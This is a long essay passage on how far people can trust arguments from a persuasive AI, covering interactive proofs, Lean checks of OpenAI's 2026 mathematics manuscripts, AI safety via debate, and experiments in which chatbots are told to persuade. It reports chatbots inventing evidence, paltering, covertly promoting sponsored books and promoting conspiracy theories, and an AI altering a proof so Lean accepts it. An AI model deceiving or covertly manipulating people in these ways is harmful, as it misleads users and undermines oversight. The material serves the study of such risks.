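The most serious problem with Fantl's advice is that people who are wrong can follow it too. A follower of Velikovsky may think he knows the truth about ancient history and attribute every objection he can't answer to the professors' cleverness. The convert could say the same about atheists. She doesn't meet Fantl's conditions, because her support for Zoroastrianism comes from a book she can't reliably judge, but the book may have convinced her that she can judge it. Fantl's advice is safer for beliefs she held on other grounds before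 anyone tried to change her mind.

### Whether to open the book

A reader who was sure to follow Bayes' rule could read the book for pleasure and finish it with the same 1% credence. But one commenter warns that people are not good at following the rule when something far more capable is trying to make them break it. Another compares such a book to a button that turns anyone who presses it into a believer, and says he would not read a book that he knew worked like this.

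If she reads none of the 1,000 books written under the amended duty and goes on rejecting their conclusions, she will be wrong in ten cases. If she reads them all, catches the tricks in half of the false ones and believes every book in which she finds nothing wrong, she will be wrong in 495. Reading would make her right more often only if she could catch the tricks in about 99% of the false books.

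It would help if someone who hadn't read the book could check it for her. In the dialogue, the friend suggests asking the AI whether its reasoning is sound. The convert refuses because the book says Ahura Mazda wouldn't like it.

Fantl argues that people should not engage open-mindedly with an argument they know is misleading, because that means being willing to lose confidence in something true. He thinks that in many cases they should not engage closed-mindedly either, since they might have to be insincere or disrespectful towards the person making the argument. A reader alone with a book doesn't have this second problem, so she is free to read it closed-mindedly, but she may not be able to, because the AI wrote it to overcome her resistance.

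Refusing to read ordinary books for the same reason would usually be a mistake. Someone in the discussion asks whether a reader should discount a book by a top Catholic theologian, who is probably cleverer than she is and can draw on the best arguments the Church has found in 2,000 years. She should allow for his skill, but he probably couldn't have argued as well for every other religion. A good argument from him should therefore raise her credence in Catholicism at least a little, and if his best arguments are weak, her credence should fall.

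She might also have practical reasons to read the AI's book. One commenter imagines a Zoroastrian Inquisition that has very good lie detectors and punishes anyone who doesn't believe. Reading the book might then be her safest option, but it would give her no more reason to think Zoroastrianism is true.

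## A powerful prover and a listener who can check

The library's reader could not learn from the AI because she had no reliable way to tell its one sound book from the rest. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described how a listener can safely learn from someone as clever as the AI and no more trustworthy. In their interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a listener who can do only a modest amount of calculation. She asks him questions, chosen partly at random, and decides from his answers whether to accept his claim. László Babai proposed a similar scheme in the same year, with the wizard Merlin as the prover and King Arthur as the listener.

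An interactive proof must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules can convince the listener.
- Protocol soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can make her accept it, whatever he does, except with some small probability.

Protocol soundness is different from the soundness of an argument. A sound argument has a true conclusion, but the listener may be unable to tell that the argument is sound. Protocol soundness is a property of a procedure. It allows a small chance that the listener accepts something false, but she can know how small that chance is before the prover says anything.

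### Showing that two graphs are different

A graph here is a set of numbered dots, some joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if the dots of one can be renumbered so that its lines join the same pairs as in the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but they are different graphs because no renumbering splits the ring in two.

Larger graphs can be much harder to compare. There are about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways to renumber 60 dots, so the listener cannot try them all. If two graphs are the same, the prover can simply show her a renumbering that works. If they are different, he has to convince her that none does. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to do this:

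1. The listener secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renumbers its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. He tells her which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this twenty times, with a new coin toss and a new renumbering each time. She accepts that the graphs are different only if he is right every time.

If the graphs are different, the prover can compare the listener's copy with both and always answer correctly. If they are the same, a random renumbering of the first looks exactly like a random renumbering of the second. The listener's copy contains no information about the coin, so even a prover of unlimited ability can only guess. The probability that he guesses correctly twenty times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

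The listener never has to compare the graphs herself. She only checks his answers against her record of the coin tosses.

### Why the prover's motives stop mattering

Twenty correct answers have a likelihood ratio of about a million to 1. If the listener started with a credence of 1% that the graphs were different, she should end at 99.99%. The protocol's soundness limits how often she accepts a false claim, but the chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on her starting credence. If she had started at one in a million, she should end at only about 51%, though another twenty correct answers would bring her close to certainty.

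With the hired arguer or the library's author, the listener had to estimate how often he would argue this well for something false, which depended on his skill and what he wanted. Here the mathematics gives her that figure for every possible prover, whether or not he is honest and whatever he stands to gain.

His motives do matter if he fails. Someone who wanted her to think two different graphs were the same could give wrong answers on purpose. So a wrong answer is strong evidence that the graphs are the same only if she thinks he was trying to convince her they were different.

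She also has to be sure of her own side of the procedure. Suppose the prover has a one in a thousand chance of being able to see her coin. If he can, he could answer correctly even if the graphs were the same, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1,000 to 1, and her credence should rise from 1% to about 91%. Further rounds would barely help. In 1986 Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any kind of claim that can be proved interactively with secret coins can also be proved when the prover sees every toss, although the procedure is different.

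The listener can't easily pass the evidence on to someone else. A friend who reads a record of the twenty questions and answers can't tell whether the prover worked out the answers or the listener gave them to him, so the friend has to trust the listener or run the test himself.

### What Shamir's theorem adds

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in a very large class called PSPACE, a result written IP = PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves. A complete written strategy might be far too long to read, because it has to answer every possible reply.

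Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the sum of the formula's values over all possible settings of the variables. There are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many for the listener to compute the sum directly.

She asks him to leave the first variable open and sum the formula over all the others. This should give a polynomial in one variable, such as 3x² + 5x + 2. She checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the total he claimed. Then she picks a number at random from a million possibilities, substitutes it for the first variable, and asks him to justify the polynomial's value there by the same method. After 100 rounds, every variable has a number, and she can work out the formula's value herself.

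If his total is wrong, his first polynomial must either fail her check or be wrong too. Suppose no variable in the formula has a power above 3. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than three numbers, so a false one will almost certainly have a false value at the number she picks. He then has to defend that false value in the next round, and so on until she exposes it with her own calculation. The chance that he escapes detection is at most 100 × 3 / 1,000,000, or 0.03%.

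### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Proof assistants, the kind of program researchers used to check Gödel's argument, offer similar protection without an exchange of questions. In October 2026, readers had to decide how far to rely on checks by one such program, Lean, when judging a large body of new mathematics.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model that it had not made public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have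 a Lean version.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, including some whose proofs needed repairs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code.

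When a result has no Lean proof, the reader has to judge the persuader's output themselves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

The failures matter because OpenAI released only the apparent successes. Suppose, for illustration, that the model correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and that for 2% of the other 3,700 it wrote a flawed proof that nobody caught before release. Then 74 of the 374 released proofs, about one in five, would be flawed, even though few of the model's failures got through. A reader who knew only about the 374 could not work out that proportion. The number of failures doesn't affect a theorem that Lean has properly checked, because its proof is valid however many other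 attempts went wrong.

### What a Lean check leaves to the reader

A reader who hears that a paper has Lean code still has to find out what the code proves. The Xena post warns that AI-generated code needs several tests first, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. According to a passage from the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 OpenAI theorems come with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims a complete proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

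So a reader who learns only that one of these theorems comes with Lean code should allow about a 13% chance that the code leaves out the main result. Suppose the code proves the main result in all the other cases, and main results without a Lean proof are right 80% of the time. Her credence in the main result should then be about 97%. If she reads the code and finds that it covers only a corollary, her credence should fall to 80%.

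A theorem in the code may look right even though its definitions give the words a different meaning. A proof checker would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A mistake in a long definition can also make a theorem vacuously true, and can be much harder to see. Lean also lets an author skip a proof by writing "sorry", or add an axiom without proving it, so the reader needs to know that nobody has used either to fill a gap. Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability, so there is a small chance that it accepts an invalid proof.

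A correct Lean proof may also differ from the proof in the paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. An AI translating a written proof into Lean can get the code accepted by changing the argument, so Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the written argument is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replies that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, a reader can be confident that the problem has been solved but should not yet trust the written proof.

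Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so none could guarantee a faithful translation of every text. Like Demski's result about filtered evidence, this rules out a method that works in all cases. An expert can still compare a particular theorem with its translation.

The disagreement can be over the meaning of one word, such as "existence". On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework physicists use to describe particles. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official statement of the Millennium Prize problem explicitly excludes this kind unless the proof also establishes further properties. If the critic is right,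 OpenAI's claim was misleading even if Lean correctly accepted every line.

A Lean proof can therefore save the reader from following hundreds of pages of argument, but she, or someone she trusts, must still understand the theorem, which takes expertise. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and just one of those had a Lean proof.

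### Debate as a check on ordinary claims

People can't put most claims into a form that Lean could check. Someone who wants to know whether a new tax would reduce poverty has no exact definition of every term and no final calculation that would expose a false answer. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that might extend some of the power of interactive proofs to such questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each pointing out mistakes in the other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his coauthors hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one.

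The judge benefits from opposed interests, as a buyer does when a seller has a rival, and the debaters can also direct her to the exact point where they disagree. Suppose one debater gives a total for a list of about a million numbers, and the other thinks it is wrong. The first has to give separate totals for the two halves of the list. If his overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, or they won't add up to it. The second debater picks a half whose total is wrong, and the first splits that half the same way. After twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

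Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. The debaters could not fake a pixel, so they were like a seller who may leave things out but may not lie.

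### A flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about the list, the honest debater can always find the wrong half. But in the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, a dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither side knows where it is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to a faulty step.

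Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. He divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a hundred ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater has run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. She knows that exactly one of his hundred claims is false, but not which. If she picks a range at random for the judge to check, there is a 99% chance that it contains no factor, and the judge will then find nothing wrong with his argument.

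Here she could show the judge the test instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The judge can't solve the problem by always believing a long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, or by always rejecting one, since some long arguments are right.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change the second debater's job. The prover still breaks his claim into parts, but his opponent, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. The prover then picks one part and argues that her estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that part until the debate reaches something the judge can assess.

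The estimator can now answer the argument about the prime number without finding the factor. She gives each range a 99% chance of containing no factor, which fits her view that exactly one range contains a factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, he can't expect to gain by challenging any of her estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation.

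An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the parts of his argument are solvable and the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in how probable its parts are. The argument about the hundred ranges is unstable, because lowering each estimate from 100% to 99% is enough to allow for a factor. An argument would be much more stable if it needed only 50 of its hundred parts to be true and 90 of them were. The method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. If a true claim has no stable argument, an honest prover will lose, and the judge should not treat his loss as proof that he was wrong. Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments.

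### Experiments with judges

Most experiments on debate have used simpler rules and measured how often judges reach the right answer. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges answered hard questions about a text they had not read. Human debaters who had read it argued for two different answers and could show the judges short quotations from it. The judges were right 84% of the time. When a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, the judges were right 74% of the time.

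Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor any arguments. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, presumably because skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped their opponent.

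Other results are less encouraging. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI systems judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. Debate consistently did better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on other tasks were mixed.

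Prior beliefs can also limit the benefit. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges were between 4 and 10 percentage points more accurate after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one. On the COVID-19 claims, people who already held mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2 points, but sceptics gained no more than 4.7.

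These figures are far weaker evidence than twenty correct answers about a pair of graphs. Suppose a judge picks the right one of two answers 84% of the time, whichever one is right. Her verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1. Someone who learned only her verdict should raise their credence in the answer she picked from 20% to about 57%, or from 1% to about 5%. The 84% is also an average for certain debaters and questions, while the one-in-a-million chance of being fooled about the graphs applies to every possible prover. A more skilful debater might mislead the same judge far more often, and she could not work out the risk in advance.

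## Chatbots instructed to persuade

Researchers can come closer to measuring how often a persuader misleads people when the persuader is a chatbot. They can tell it which side to take and whether it may lie, then run hundreds of conversations with the same instructions.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI model argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. This suggests that evidence can change such people's minds. But the model argued only against conspiracy theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been just as convincing arguing for them.

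### More claims, less accuracy

The largest study of the subject, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* the following year. It had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and each model was told which position to defend. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, compared with people who had no such conversation. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

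The researchers also varied how the models argued. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to ask about her views before arguing, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

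The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under its other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, the chatbot moved people's opinions 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

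The false claims were probably a side effect of prompting models to produce many facts, apparently because the models didn't have enough true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

A listener shouldn't be very impressed by a chatbot's 25 facts in favour of a policy, since the chatbot could have found, or invented, about as many against it.

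### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They also included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The most persuasive members of each group could win up to £1,000.

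| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

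The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very bad at spotting false claims, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with how strongly listeners felt the partner had lied or made things up.

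The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

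Most political positions aren't simply true or false, so these experiments can't show whether AI persuades better when it is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. A fact-checking program classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

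The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard version to always use accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
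|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with a truth rule | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the truth rule, the chatbot increased people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it decreased it. Participants in the first experiment rated its arguments for conspiracy theories slightly higher than its arguments against them, and considered it about equally unbiased in both roles.

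The truth rule cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left the fall almost unchanged. One reason is that the chatbot didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. In the others, it promoted the theory but raised belief by only 64% as much as it did without the rule.

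Part of that remaining effect comes from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of truth-bound conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate. The rule limited what the chatbot could state, but the chatbot could still leave out context or place true facts side by side to suggest something false.

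The researchers also tested whether a second chatbot, given a transcript of the first conversation, could undo the first one's persuasion by rebutting its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory then dropped below its original level. In a fourth experiment, participants who had heard the case against a theory went through the same kind of correction, and their belief stayed low. So the correction didn't just move people towards the view of whoever had spoken last.

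### How much being persuaded counts as evidence

Suppose a listener knows that a chatbot was instructed to defend a claim, and it shifts her belief towards that claim. If the chatbot shifts people's beliefs equally far towards truths and falsehoods, the shift in her own belief is almost no evidence about whether the claim is true. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, as it was for the library's reader.

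Despite the equal averages, the chatbot in the first experiment moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. A shift that large is therefore evidence for the chatbot's side, by a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. A listener who began at 50% and now feels 90% sure should be only about 70% sure. Even 70% may be too high, because participants began at 55 on average and so had slightly more room to move down than up.

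The truth rule should make persuasion better evidence, but the average shifts don't give a likelihood ratio directly. If everyone the chatbot persuades moves by the same amount, the average shift is proportional to the number of people persuaded, and the ratio is roughly 11.0 divided by 4.6, or about 2.4.

That is too high for a listener who has watched the chatbot defend its assigned claim, because the 4.6 includes conversations in which it argued the other way, and she knows hers wasn't one of them. Under the truth rule, the chatbot complied in 99.5% of conversations when told to argue against the conspiracy theory and in 85.2% when told to argue for it, a ratio of about 1.2. When it complied, its effect was about 1.4 times as large against the theories as for them. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.6.

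| What the listener observes | Rough likelihood ratio for the assigned claim | Credence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Without a truth rule, the chatbot moves her | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Without a truth rule, it moves her at least 40 points | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| With a truth rule, it defends the claim and moves her | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| With a truth rule, it fails to defend the claim | 1 to 30 | 3% |

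The last row is by far the strongest evidence, so a chatbot with a truth rule is most informative when it fails to make the case. The 30 is uncertain, though, because it depends on about two conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue against a theory. The figures also come from famous conspiracy theories, and the model's training data presumably included plenty of accurate information about them. The rule would probably do less to weaken the case for a false claim that the model couldn't recognise as false.

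*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct measure, a quiz that paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. For each question, an adviser had secret instructions to push either the right answer or the wrong one. Some advisers were people who earned a bonus for success, and others were Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

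Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but its advantage was larger for wrong answers. Quiz takers were about 1.9 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one from Claude, and about 2.4 times as likely from a human. If an observer learns only that a quiz taker accepted the adviser's answer, this is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right when the adviser was Claude.

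Both ratios overstate the effect of persuasion, since many quiz takers would have known the right answer without help. Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human advisers' didn't. Liu and colleagues think that quiz takers complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. A user who asks a chatbot about tax policy or ancient history seldom gets such quick feedback.

### Legal and company rules

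A user would like to know whether her chatbot may invent evidence, must tell the truth, or has no side to defend. Several rules are relevant to this question.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A chatbot that invented evidence to talk someone out of medical treatment could well break the law, but one that gave accurate, one-sided arguments for a tax cut probably wouldn't, even if it shifted people's views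 by 10 points.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the same law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) point out in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that users therefore learn what the system is but not its purpose. EU law on political advertising goes further by requiring advertisements to name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots.

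Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict how their models may persuade people. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to create false impressions, whether by lying or by paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also says that Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says that its models should not deceive users or steer them towards the model's own agenda. Both documents allow a model to write a persuasive essay for a user who asks for one.

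These rules don't reliably predict what a model will do under other instructions. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations. About 41% of its claims for the theories were false, and it raised belief by 23 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also usually complied, and more than 80% of their claims were false. The participants had not asked for a persuasive essay, so Anthropic's exception for persuasive writing hardly covers Claude's conduct.

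For someone who knows about this experiment, GPT-5.2's support for a claim is some evidence that the claim is true. Suppose that, when told to, the model would always defend a true claim and would defend a false one 21% of the time. Its defence of a claim would then favour the claim by almost 5 to 1. But the listener has to be sure that she is talking to GPT-5.2 and that nobody has altered it, because someone who wanted to mislead her could choose a more obedient model.

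### Whether a user can check

A user normally can't see the instructions that a company or campaign has given its chatbot. She can look up individual claims, but this won't show her what the chatbot left out. Researchers knew the instructions and ran hundreds of conversations to find out how often the models followed them. A user has only her own conversation, and can't see what the same chatbot would have told her under the opposite instructions.

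A listener can't rely on her own sense of whether something is wrong. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a chatbot's enthusiasm for them was no evidence of their quality.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
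|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score that counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The warning and labels together made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it became less persuasive, but only 14.6% of users reported noticing any bias.

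So a user who notices nothing suspicious should be only slightly reassured. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that her chatbot is secretly promoting something in this way, and that 10% of people would suspect bias even in an honest chatbot. If she notices nothing suspicious, her credence should fall only to about 19%. Concluding that the chatbot is honest would be a weak argument from ignorance, because she would probably have missed any bias.

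A better disclosure helps more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a chatbot argue for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults, all of whom knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

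The chatbot moved the first group by 12.6 points and the second by 13.1. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. The chatbot moved the third group by only 6.3 points. These participants silently argued back more and judged the conversation more manipulative.

It's hard to say whether 6.3 points was the right amount. Some of the chatbot's facts may have been both true and new to participants, which could justify some change of mind. The policies had no correct rating, so the experiment can't show whether the third group discounted what the chatbot said too much or too little.

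The disclosure in this experiment was accurate because the researchers wrote it. Outside the lab, a campaign could disclose harmless instructions and use different ones, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. A campaign could also publish a truth rule and not apply it. If the listener thinks the chatbot's truth rule has only a 50% chance of being in force, the ratio of 1.6 to 1 drops to about 1.2 to 1, which would raise her credence from 50% to only about 55%. An inspector with access to the instructions and conversation logs could give her better grounds for trust, but she would have to trust the inspector.

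### Whether persuasive power is the main worry

Some philosophers think the fear of AI persuasion is exaggerated. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna argues that AI is roughly as persuasive as people, and may never be much more so. Most of the experiments he cites, which tested the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4, found them about as persuasive as human writers or debaters. He also argues that people are hard to persuade, because evolution has made them alert to signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. For McKenna, the real danger is that AI can produce arguments in enormous quantities, and that only a few powerful organisations can afford to build and run it. Those organisations could then dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments".

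The 2026 experiments are strong evidence against the first part of this. In text conversations, AI models were more persuasive than people who had trained for years, had prepared in advance and had money at stake. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners are naturally vigilant. Participants in several experiments barely distinguished false claims from true ones, and most of the book buyers didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them.

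The same experiments give some support to the rest of McKenna's case. AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at human speed, so even within a single conversation its advantage came from how much it wrote. It was also far from able to convince anyone of anything. Of the people who initially opposed its position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

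Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to charity.

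The participants were paid to take part, and their political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to hold ordinary voters' attention for that long. Voters may also be harder to move about candidates than about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

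Scale could matter more than any of these differences in skill. Suppose a campaign can afford either 10,000 conversations with canvassers or a million with a chatbot. The chatbot would have a hundred times as many conversations, a larger advantage than its lasting effect per conversation, which is nearly five times the canvassers' if we take the follow-up's estimates at face value.

If rival campaigns can all use equally good AI, their advantages may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that build the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for.
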